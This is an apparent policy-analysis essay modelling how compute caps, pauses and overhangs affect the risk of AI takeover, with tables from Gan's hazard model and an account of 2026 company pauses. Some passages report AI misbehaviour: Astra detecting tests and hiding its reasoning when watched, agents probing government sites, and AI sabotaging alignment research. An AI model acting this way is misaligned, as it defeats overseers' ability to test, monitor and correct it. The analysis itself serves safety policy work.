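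Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing and that the full-speed risk is still 75 percent. State and step hazard then contribute 0.693 each to the total of 1.386. Under the floors, the step hazard stays at 0.693, but the state hazard rises to about 0.93 because the company spends longer at every level. The total rises to 1.63, which increases the risk by 5.4 percentage points to 80.4 percent.

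The state hazard grows by 35 percent, although the takeoff period is two thirds longer, because most of the extra months come early, when AI is less dangerous. At the start, the company spends 2.55 times as long at each level as it would at full speed, but by the end it spends only 1.27 times as long. The result also depends on the even split between the two kinds of hazard. The same floors would raise the risk to about 85 percent if all the danger were state hazard, and would leave it at 75 percent if all the danger were step hazard.

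Now suppose safety research is as productive as in Gan's fit. Under the floors, S grows 1.6 times as fast as usual and for 30 months instead of 18, so it ends at 4.2 instead of 1.55. The most capable AI is about a fourteenth as dangerous per month as it would have been at full speed, even before counting the slower pace. The risk over the whole period falls by 58.6 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 16 percent.

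The floors change two things at once, because they slow capability research and also give safety research five times its usual share of compute. Gan reports results for extra safety compute without a slowdown and for both changes together. His equations also give the missing combination, in which the company slows down and hands the freed compute to customers:

| | 5 percent of compute on safety | 25 percent on safety |
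|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 75 percent risk | 46 percent risk |
| Slowed, 30 months | 47 percent risk | 16 percent risk |

A year's delay and a fivefold increase in safety's share of compute lower the risk by almost the same amount. In this scenario, a government that couldn't slow companies down could reduce risk about as much by making them use a quarter of their compute for safety, provided they took the added compute from serving customers. A company could also take it from capability research, which would slow the company down. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), finds that it is better to take the compute from customers if they will get a large enough share once the takeoff is over, and that otherwise some should come from capability research too.

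The 16 percent figure needs particular caution. The AI Futures Project expects a constant limit on research compute to work worse than a well-run ceiling on risk, and its example gives the ceiling a risk of 40 percent. Yet Gan's model, fitted to that same example, gives the floors a risk far below 40 percent. Gan explains the 40 percent by a year of research at the usual 5 percent share, so in his model a rule that adds a year and multiplies the share by five has to do much better. If the AI Futures Project's ranking is right, safety research is less productive than Gan's value of m implies, or extra safety compute helps less than his formula implies.

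The risk under the floors depends heavily on how productive safety research is. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every row of the following table.

| Later hazard removed by a month of ordinary safety research | Risk under the floors |
|---|---|
| None | 80 percent |
| 0.6 percent | 75 percent |
| 2.1 percent | 60 percent |
| 4.2 percent | 40 percent |
| 8.3 percent (Gan's fit) | 16 percent |
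| 12.1 percent | 7 percent |

The second row, which follows from Gan's equations, is the break-even point. Research would have to be about fourteen times less productive than in his fit before the floors did harm. The claim that floors would lower the risk is therefore easier to defend than any claim about how much they would lower it.

Every row keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, so Gan has to make AI itself less dangerous whenever he makes research less productive. At full speed, Gan's company still does 18 months of ordinary safety research, which in his fit removes almost four fifths of the final hazard. If research did nothing and AI were inherently as dangerous as in that fit, the full-speed risk would be 99.6 percent, and the floors would add only another 0.2 points. Keeping the risk at 75 percent suits somebody who is fairly confident of that figure but unsure what keeps it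 from being higher.

### What is known about safety productivity

No one has measured how much hazard safety research removes, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion. Amodei believes that safety researchers achieve far more with current models than they could a few years ago. The AI Futures Project likewise expects time to become more valuable late in the takeoff period, when smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Neither gives a number. Even if research has become many times more productive, it could remove 1 percent or 10 percent of later hazard a month.

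The most direct measurement would compare how often catastrophes happen with and without some amount of safety research, but there have been no AI takeovers to count. It is also unclear what should count as one, because a takeover would probably happen in many steps, as the AI Futures Project points out. If the threshold were a billion deaths, it would be reached too late for governments to act. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

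Outside assessments could fill some of the gap. For example, METR has published a report on the risks from frontier AI companies, using internal information that several companies shared. The AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no quantitative estimates of risk, which setting a ceiling and measuring safety productivity would both require.

Researchers can measure narrower things, such as how often a model sabotages a task in a test. Suppose a new training method cuts that rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. The hazard would fall tenfold only if the model behaved in real use as it does in the test, the remaining sabotage were no worse than the sabotage the method removed, and the chance of catastrophe fell in proportion to the number of attempts. The last condition could fail if an AI system that makes fewer attempts makes better ones.

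The method would also have to keep working on stronger models. This matters especially for delay, because most of the benefit in Gan's calculation comes from research on early AI that protects much more capable AI later. In his main scenario, he assumes that none of this knowledge loses its value. If half of it is lost over the takeoff period, the floors lower the risk by 47 points instead of 59. We can't determine from a test on today's models which assumption is closer to the truth.

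Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the safety work themselves, is the most obvious way for safety productivity to rise quickly. Its effect on the hazard depends on how much research the AI systems complete each month and how much danger each piece of research removes. Experiments can measure the amount of research by giving AI systems and people the same projects and comparing their time, cost and scores. Finishing alignment projects ten times faster than people would be important, but it wouldn't show how much danger each project removes, because the faster research might solve the easy problems and leave the ones that cause catastrophes.

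Capability research is easier to score than alignment research. In METR's comparison of people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, researchers could judge a change to the training method by whether it made training faster. Alignment researchers can also construct tasks with a known right answer, but they may have no reliable way to tell whether a method has worked on AI that understands more than the people checking it.

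If the AI doing the research is misaligned, it could sabotage the work. A count of finished projects would then overstate how much people had learned, and S could stay the same or even fall while research output rose.

In Gan's main scenario, better AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff period but doesn't speed up safety research. This is too pessimistic if automated alignment research works well. When Gan lets safety productivity triple by the end of the period, the floors lower the risk by 63 points instead of 59. The difference is small partly because most of the productivity gain comes late in the takeoff period. It would be larger if AI could speed up safety research early on.

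Safety research may also depend more on time than on compute. Gan's formula assumes that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge would continue with no compute devoted to safety, because staff would still learn by watching how models behave in use. The even split is another illustrative choice. If most learning came from such observation, delay would help under almost any rule, and moving chips to safety research would add little. If nearly all of it came from large experiments, most of the time gained by a pause would be wasted if every chip went to serving customers.

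The AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk could, as a by-product, produce better evidence of how productive safety research is. If the outside assessors estimated a company's risk before and after a year of safety research, while its models stayed the same, the change in their estimates would measure that productivity in the right units. The estimates would still be judgments, but assessors who disagree about how dangerous a company is might agree on how much safer it has become. A year of research at Gan's rate would cut their hazard estimates by nearly two thirds, and a year at 3.6 percent a month would cut them by about a third.

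## Restricting early, late or step by step

A government that can delay advanced AI by a year has to decide when during the takeoff period to use that year. Gan's model supports using it at the beginning, while the AI Futures Project and the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefer to save it until much stronger AI exists. The disagreement is mainly about how much safety research benefits from stronger AI and whether lessons from early AI still apply to later AI.

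### What a month of pause is worth

Suppose a company stops improving its models for a short time, continues its safety research, and then resumes the path it was on. In symbols, the value that Gan gives to a month of such a pause is

v(t) = m·A(t) − w(t)

Here m is the monthly growth in safety knowledge, A(t) is the hazard still ahead at date t, and w(t) is the monthly hazard of standing still. A pause of d months exposes the world to about w·d of hazard. It also adds m·d to safety knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−md). If the pause is short, this factor is roughly 1 − md, so the pause removes about md·A of later hazard. The net reduction in hazard is md·A − w·d, and dividing by d gives the value of a month's pause, m·A − w.

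At the Automated Coder milestone, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so a month of pause saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Gan's equations give these values for later months of an 18-month takeoff:

| Month when the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Monthly hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
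| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value falls by only a quarter in the first year, then falls steeply and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the AI in use is dangerous and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. These figures depend on the illustrative judgments behind Gan's scenario.

The company's use of the freed compute greatly affects how much a month's pause helps, but barely affects the last date on which pausing helps. If the compute goes to safety research, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, a month's pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If all compute goes to customers, knowledge grows at half the usual rate and pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

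A year-long pause with the freed compute spent on safety research leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it begins at once. In the same equations, the risk is 23 percent if the pause begins at month 9, 31 percent at month 12 and 50 percent at month 15. Knowledge gained during a late pause can't undo the risk already taken. A company that waits until month 12 has by then incurred a cumulative hazard of 0.158, about as much as it would incur over the whole takeoff if it paused immediately.

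Gan assumes that the company keeps using its newest AI while it pauses. If it withdrew that AI instead, w would be close to zero and a late pause would no longer raise the risk. A month of pausing early would still be worth more than a month of pausing late, because A only falls.

### The case for saving the delay

Compute floors add most of their extra time early. In Gan's version, which leaves 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the first half of the capability gain. The AI Futures Project proposed the floors but thinks most of the extra time should come late. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous late in the takeoff, and that time is more useful then because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

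Gan's model includes the danger of late AI, but research done at the start also protects against hazards at the end, so the best time to prepare for a late danger can still be early. A late danger is therefore not enough reason to wait. The argument for waiting has to depend on how much more progress researchers could make on safety with stronger AI.

Without such a gain, a late slowdown barely lowers the risk. Suppose a company develops AI at full speed until it reaches the middle of the capability range, at about month 15, and then has to take a year longer over the rest. Under Gan's equations, capability research would have to fall from 50 percent of compute to 0.9 percent. If safety research gets 25 percent of compute throughout, the risk of catastrophe is 45 percent, compared with 46 percent without any slowdown. Spreading the same delay over the whole takeoff, with capability research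 at 7.7 percent of compute, lowers the risk to 16 percent. The late slowdown allows more safety research, but the company has its most dangerous AI in use during the extra year.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI (artificial general intelligence) is ready to deploy. Bostrom calls the time before that point Phase 1 and any deliberate delay after it Phase 2. In Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems without knowing the design that will finally matter. When Phase 2 begins, they get a "safety windfall" because they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. He assumes that progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, falls back to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow.

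With these rates of safety progress, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years once AGI is ready. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is also better to reach that point sooner, because a month of safety research achieves more then. He summarizes this plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, the model assumes this windfall in safety progress, and Bostrom has no measurements of how fast safety research would go in each phase.

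His pauses are also short because he aims to maximise the expected length and quality of existing people's lives, not to minimise the risk of catastrophe, and many of those people would die during a pause. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only alternative were never to build it, building it at once would therefore raise life expectancy even if the risk of catastrophe were nearly 97 percent.

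How long to wait depends heavily on the objective. In the earlier example, where a system's risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, avoiding catastrophe meant waiting 11 years, until the risk was about 4 percent. Bostrom's basic formula, which treats waiting as a greater loss, gives a wait of about 7 years and a risk of about 10 percent.

In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that for future work. Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom denies that his analysis alone supports any particular policy. A government that mainly wants to avoid catastrophe can use his idea of a windfall without adopting his waiting times.

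Bostrom's pause also differs from Gan's because the AGI is finished but not widely deployed, and researchers can keep it in a constrained environment. In Gan's model, an equally capable AI would be in use and dangerous. A late pause is therefore more attractive if companies can contain the system, although Bostrom warns that weaker AI already in use could make waiting more dangerous.

### What would make waiting worthwhile

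Gan tests the argument for waiting by changing two assumptions. He lets the productivity of a month of safety research rise up to threefold as AI improves, and he lets safety knowledge lose up to half its value between the Automated Coder and the end of the takeoff. In each case the company pauses for 12 months and moves its capability compute into safety research. The risk without a pause is always 75 percent.

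| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk reduction if the pause starts at once | Risk reduction at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100 percent | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100 percent | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50 percent | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
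| Three times as high | 50 percent | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the productivity of research doesn't change the best time to start restrictions if early knowledge lasts. Losing half of that knowledge delays the best start by two months, but waiting lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. A substantial wait is worthwhile only if both changes apply, and even then the risk is 27 percent instead of 30.

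Month 9.2 is also still fairly early in the takeoff. A company running at full speed has by then covered less than a fifth of the capability range and needs about six more months to reach the middle. So even the case most favourable to waiting doesn't support delaying the first pause until near the end of the takeoff.

Waiting by mistake adds more risk than starting too early by mistake, at least in these cases. If knowledge lasts and productivity stays constant, a company that waits until month 9.2 has a 24 percent risk instead of 15. If productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, a company that starts at once has only 3 points more risk than if it had waited. Larger changes could reverse this. Someone who expects advanced AI to make alignment research a hundred times as productive won't consider a threefold increase a fair test, and no measurement rules out that view.

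Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If it continues, he finds another reason to delay late, because knowledge gained near the end also protects against the danger that follows.

### From timing to schedules

A cap that starts strict and then eases puts the delay at the start. In Gan's version, the cap on capability research is zero for a year. The company then gets the absolute amount of research compute it would have had a year earlier, so it repeats its old path a year late. Because its total compute has quadrupled, capability research takes an eighth of it instead of half. If the cap disappeared completely after the pause, the company would make up some of the lost time. In Gan's example of this, the pause starts at month 1.5 and the remaining risk is 20 percent instead of 15.

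Starting with mild limits and tightening them later suits someone who expects a large windfall from stronger AI, because companies can reach useful systems quickly before the severe cuts begin. But the cuts have to come on time. In Gan's full-speed scenario, if a government took three months to confirm that the company had passed the middle of the capability range and issue an order, the order would come too late to affect the takeoff at all.

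The government could fix the date of each change in advance. Companies and inspectors would know what to expect, and nobody could delay a tightening by disputing a test result. But the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. A cap that tightened in January 2029 could come after an 18-month takeoff that began in early 2027 was over, or a year or more before a takeoff that began in 2030.

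Capability triggers avoid that problem by linking the cap to what models can do. The AI Futures Project would base changes to its compute floors on a broad index of capability, or on tests of how well AI automates AI research. It also considers a ban on using models for AI research if they exceed a fixed capability level. It thinks this level would have to be fairly high in a purely domestic scheme.

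A trigger must be set well below the capability it is meant to guard against. In Gan's scenario, less than a month separates the middle of the capability range from the date when an ordinary pause begins to raise the risk. A trigger at about a fifth of the range would give the government roughly six months before the company reached the middle. The trigger would also need to cover companies' unreleased models, because a test of public models could miss the most advanced ones.

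A rise in capability is a reason to tighten compute limits, but the passage of time is a poor reason to loosen them if safety research has stalled. Pachocki's steps tie each higher limit to a safety milestone. Bostrom explores a similar rule for deploying AGI. He starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and imagines a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. Under the best policy, developers deploy early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so the date depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance.

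Passing a single test would be weak grounds for loosening a compute cap. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes four tests out of five. Repeated tests can identify a terrible system, but he notes that they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They are also useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

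### Whether to start before the takeoff

The AI Futures Project compares different start dates for its compute floors, which then stay in place indefinitely. An earlier start delays the Automated Coder but adds less time to the takeoff that follows. Extending Gan's equations to the years before that milestone shows how large the difference could be. In the table, capability research falls from 50 percent of compute to 7.7 percent on the date shown.

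| Start of the floors | Delay to the Automated Coder | Length of the takeoff | Delay to the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 18 months | None |
| At the Automated Coder | None | 30 months | 12 months |
| One year earlier | 10 months | 22 months | 14 months |
| Two years earlier | 13 months | 20 months | 15 months |

Starting the cap a year earlier delays the end of the takeoff by only two more months and shortens the takeoff itself by almost eight months. This happens because the cap is a constant share of a growing total. By the time the company reaches the Automated Coder, it has far more compute than it would have had without the delay, so the same share allows faster research.

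Whether the exchange lowers risk depends on how much of the earlier research applies to later AI. Gan counts no danger during the extra months before the Automated Coder. With a quarter of compute going to safety research, starting at the Automated Coder leaves a 16 percent risk. Starting a year earlier lowers the risk to about 5 percent if all the additional knowledge applies to later AI, but raises it to about 33 percent if none does. The earlier start lowers risk if at least about 40 percent of that knowledge carries over.

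Some members of the AI Futures Project think strict limits today would clearly do good on average, while others expect them to be neutral or only slightly good, partly because their forecasts for the Automated Coder differ. They all support a moderate trial, and they think its most useful rule would require companies to use somewhere between 5 and 20 percent of their compute for safety research.

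Some of their arguments for starting early have little to do with the hazard curve. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder may change its mind before then, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when more dangerous AI arrives. An early limit would also set a precedent, and officials would learn from it how to run a strict one. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause when it matters. A trial safety share carries less of that risk than a full pause, because companies can keep developing AI while auditors learn to check how the companies use their compute.

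An early restriction can also use up a lead over rivals that a country may need later. The AI Futures Project finds this less clear than it appears, because a fast developer with poor security may have its best models stolen. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could have a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. Slowing down at low capability would also leave less worth stealing or copying in the meantime.

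*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival that keeps developing at full speed. If both countries race, the risk of a catastrophe from either is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for a year at the start and does safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent, though the rival has then caught up. With the compute floors, the risk is 41 percent. But it rises to 97 percent under a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the leader mainly near the end, and to 87 percent under a lag on the models used for research, which also delays development late.

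In both cases where risk rises, the rival gets close to the leader when capability is already high, and the rival's AI adds to the danger. Gan assumes that the rival accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes its takeoff. If those assumptions are roughly right, a country that saves its lead for a slowdown near the end may be using it at the worst time.

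## What happens when a restriction loosens or ends

Whether a government restricts AI early or late, it eventually has to decide how companies may speed up again. During the restriction, companies can still buy chips, collect data, improve their methods and raise money. They accumulate resources that they can't yet use to build stronger AI, which researchers call an overhang. The worry is that companies would use all of these resources at once when the limit ended, and AI would then advance faster than it would have without a limit.

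### How an overhang grows

The size of a chip overhang is the ratio of the chips companies own to the chips they may use for building stronger AI. If the stock starts at K0 and grows at rate G, and the cap starts at C0 and grows at rate g, then after t years the ratio is

(K0/C0)·e^((G − g)t)

The overhang grows whenever the cap rises more slowly than the stock, so it can grow even while the cap is rising. A limit on use changes only g, while a limit on chip production lowers G.

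Suppose companies may use all their chips on the first day, and their stock doubles every six months unless somebody limits production, as in Gan's illustrative scenario. The table shows how many chips companies would own for each one they could use.

| Schedule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on use, no limit on production | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Cap on use rises 58 percent a year, no limit on production | 2.5 | 6.4 | 16 |
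| Fixed cap on use, factories keep to their first-day output | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Fixed cap on use, no new chips | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Holding chip factories to their first-day output shrinks the three-year overhang from 64 to about 5. The effect also lasts for a while after the limit ends, because new factories and data centres take years to build. But the limit leaves fewer chips for customers and safety research.

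Limits on use affect chip purchases indirectly. If companies had to leave their spare chips idle, they would have little reason to buy more. Under the AI Futures Project's compute floors, spare chips earn money by serving customers, so companies can keep buying. All of those chips could then go to capability research on the day the rule ended. The rules that cost companies least may therefore leave the largest overhang when they end.

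The stock of AI chips can't double every six months forever. It has grown quickly partly because AI has been taking a growing share of all computing hardware. Once that share is large, growth should slow towards the pace of hardware in general, which doubles roughly every two years. At that pace, three years under a fixed cap would leave a 2.8-fold overhang instead of a 64-fold one. AI that helps to design and make chips could speed growth up again.

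Better algorithms add most to the overhang under a complete pause, because no new model can use them. If chips quadruple and algorithms become three times as efficient during a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards can use 12 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. Under a cap that still allows small runs, companies use the new algorithms in those runs, so when the cap loosens or ends, the jump from the best permitted model comes mainly from the extra chips.

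### The debate over a jump

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics of pauses replied that chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so progress would jump when training resumed. That year, a commenter objected to the 0.2 OOMs target on similar grounds, warning that somebody could exploit the unused chips while the limit was still in force.

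One reply was that avoiding an overhang can be more dangerous than having one. Dangerous AI may not need much more compute than developers already use. If so, racing ahead to keep the overhang small brings the danger sooner. Stopping a few rule-breakers from using spare chips might also be easier than solving alignment in a hurry.

Gan notes that the AI Futures Project still warns of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement ends with a lot of unused compute, and that Bostrom lists an overhang as one way a pause can backfire. But Gan's own calculation shows that a jump can sometimes lower the risk.

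### A pause that teaches nothing

Suppose a company stops capability research for 12 months at the Automated Coder milestone, and its safety research achieves nothing. Its total compute keeps doubling every six months. After the pause, it again uses half its compute for capability research, with no further limit.

By then the company has four times as much compute. Research speed grows with the square root of compute in Gan's scenario, so the company resumes at twice the speed it would have had at the same level of capability without the pause. The advantage shrinks to 1.35 times by the end of the takeoff, because the company would also have gained compute during the takeoff without the pause. After the year-long pause, the takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18, so it ends 5.2 months late rather than 12.

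Gan splits the effect on risk into the hazard of waiting and the hazard that the company avoids afterwards:

1. During the pause, the AI already in use has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. Twelve months of waiting add 0.028.
2. After the pause, the company spends less time at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. That saves 0.201 of state hazard.
3. The step hazard stays at 0.693, because the company still covers the same range of capability.
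4. The total falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent, or by 4.7 percentage points.

This is consistent with the earlier result that slowing down at every level raises risk when research achieves nothing. The pause adds time only at the lowest level, where the AI is fairly safe, and the overhang removes time at the dangerous levels above it. If chip purchases had also stopped during the pause, the company would have had no overhang, and the risk would have risen by 0.7 points.

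A later pause reduces the hazard afterwards by almost as much as an earlier one, but it adds more hazard while the company waits because the AI in use is more dangerous. The two effects cancel if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. In Gan's slower version, where the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, a pause at the start lowers the risk by 2.3 points, and pauses that start before month 30 still lower it.

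The benefit also depends on how steeply danger rises with capability. If AI had the same state hazard at every capability level, the company would gain nothing by hurrying through the later levels, and the extra 5.2 months would raise the risk by about 4.6 points.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Gan assumes that monthly step hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, so faster progress doesn't change the total step hazard. He acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. This could happen if hurried developers tested each model less before using it to build the next.

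The next table extends Gan's equations to longer pauses and adds a version in which step hazard rises with the square of speed. In both versions, safety research still has no effect and the full-speed risk is 75 percent.

| Length of pause | Length of takeoff afterwards | Delay to the end of takeoff | Risk if step hazard is proportional to speed | Risk if it rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
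| None | 18 months | None | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 70 percent | 78 percent |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 65 percent | 85 percent |
| 5 years | 1.0 month | 43 months | 59 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

The result in the bottom row depends heavily on how step hazard is assumed to scale with speed. After five years of doubling, the company has about 1,000 times as much compute and completes the takeoff in a month. If step hazard is proportional to speed, this is the safest case in the table because dangerous AI is in use so briefly, but if it is proportional to the square of speed, catastrophe is nearly certain. Developers probably could not fit 18 months of progress into one month without making each step more dangerous, so the 59 percent figure deserves little trust.

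For a one-year pause, the benefit disappears once step hazard rises with speed to the power of about 1.6. Nobody has measured that power.

A fast restart also raises risk more if safety research works. The company finishes the takeoff in 11.2 months instead of 18, so it loses 6.8 months of safety research. Gan fits the productivity of this research to the AI Futures Project's example, and at that rate the lost months would have cut the hazard of the final AI by 44 percent. This is why removing the cap completely after an early pause leaves a 20 percent risk in his scenario instead of 15 percent.

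### Loosening gradually

Instead of removing a cap in one day, a government can raise it until it no longer restricts anyone. Closing a gap of size R takes

ln(R) / (g − G)

years, so the cap has to grow faster than the compute that developers would otherwise use. In the earlier example, two years of a flat cap left a 32-fold gap between the largest permitted training run and the unrestricted level. If the unrestricted level kept quadrupling every year and the cap grew sixteenfold a year, the gap would take two and a half years to close. All that time, training runs would double every three months, compared with every six months before the restriction.

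A cap can be loosened much more gradually if hardware growth slows first. If the unrestricted level doubled only every two years, a cap that quadrupled every year would close the same gap in 3.3 years, and training runs would never grow faster than before. A government that plans to lift a cap therefore has a reason to limit chip production some time beforehand.

The 2023 debate over the 0.2 OOMs target produced a compromise of this kind, in which the cap would grow more slowly than AI compute was growing then but slightly faster than hardware in general. The target allows growth of 58 percent a year, while Moore's law works out to 41 percent. At those rates, a tenfold gap would take about 20 years to close. That suits a timetable that runs to 2050 but would be far too slow after a short pause.

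A government could also keep restricting capability research and decide how the spare chips are used. In Gan's scenario, a company that repeats its old path a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research. The rest can serve customers or go to safety research. If the company spends all its compute on safety during the year's pause and then returns to its usual 5 percent share, the risk of catastrophe is 9 percent. If all the spare compute goes to safety after the pause too, the risk falls to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years. The extra chips that make suddenly lifting the restriction dangerous can therefore provide a good deal of protection, as long as the restriction on capability research continues and safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

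### Conditions for the end

A rule can require companies to pass a safety test before they continue, instead of setting an end date. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice group, compares these checkpoints to inspecting a skyscraper before adding more floors. A company loses almost no time if it can quickly show that it controls its AI, but it has to solve any serious problem before continuing.

The tests may not be good enough for this. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that somebody was testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The testers couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A checkpoint also comes after the dangerous model exists, when somebody could steal it.

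A safety condition for loosening a restriction doesn't control how fast AI development restarts. If researchers take five years to meet the condition, five years of new chips and methods may have accumulated by then. Loosening would be safer if the condition determined when it began and a separate rule limited its pace.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused any deal, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. He thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small.

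One deal he would accept is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international effort to slow AI, with a pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040. The size of the overhang in 2040 would depend mostly on the chip supply. If the number of chips doubled every two years, there would be nearly six times as many as in 2035, and if it doubled every six months, about 1,000 times as many. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from the nuclear doctrine that neither side attacks if both would be destroyed. If each country could destroy the other's data centres, a stockpile of chips would be less useful to a country that broke the deal, but the threat wouldn't slow anyone once both countries had agreed to restart.

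### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies briefly stopped some of their own training in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. 80,000 Hours says OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking.

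In September OpenAI paused training again, along with evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This pause had no set end date, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition for resuming.

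Anthropic's pause affected pre-training, an earlier stage of development. Amodei announced in his November essay that the company would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that dozens of staff had already moved from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and that well over 100 more were following. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

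Smaller experiments continued during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some but by no means all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Moving staff to security and alignment should also limit the overhang, because they are no longer looking for ways to make models more capable.

Nobody appears to have measured how much time either company recovered. As a rough estimate, a company that doubles its chips every six months has about 17 percent more after six weeks. A training run that would have taken 13 weeks then takes about 11, so the company recovers about two of the six weeks. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it recovers a little over three. The company could instead spend the extra compute on a larger model, which would arrive later but be more capable.

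Measuring the effect of a pause would require comparing when a company reached certain capabilities with when it had planned to reach them before the pause. Outsiders can't make that comparison for Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training begins. The article's author still believes that Anthropic changed its schedule, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

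The delay also had little visible effect on products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It did hold back the general release of some newer models, and Amodei called the delays to internal and commercial launches costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The closest thing to an estimate of lost time is for an earlier delay. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

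## Rivals, hidden compute and how long a restriction can last

A compute schedule slows only the developers who obey it. Other companies, countries or a secret project may keep going, which limits how strict a schedule can usefully be and how long it can last.

### When one company slows down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how fast three competing companies would develop AI if each chose its own pace. Slowing down lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every company, but it also delays a company's profits and makes it less likely to lead the market.

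Let V be the cumulative hazard that a month of delay would remove if all the companies slowed down together. A company choosing for itself accepts the month only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of companies, here three, and r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. The discount rate is multiplied by three because a company that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard. The other term represents the race for market leadership. The prize for winning, π, is half of the industry's value, and κ measures how much speed improves the odds. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

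A competing company therefore accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percent of cumulative hazard. If one rule binds all three companies, the month has to remove only 0.25 percent, because somebody wins the prize at any common pace. In Gan's scenario, the common rule that suits the companies best cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 69 months and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent.

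If one company alone adopts that 0.06 percent share, its rivals slow down only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves.

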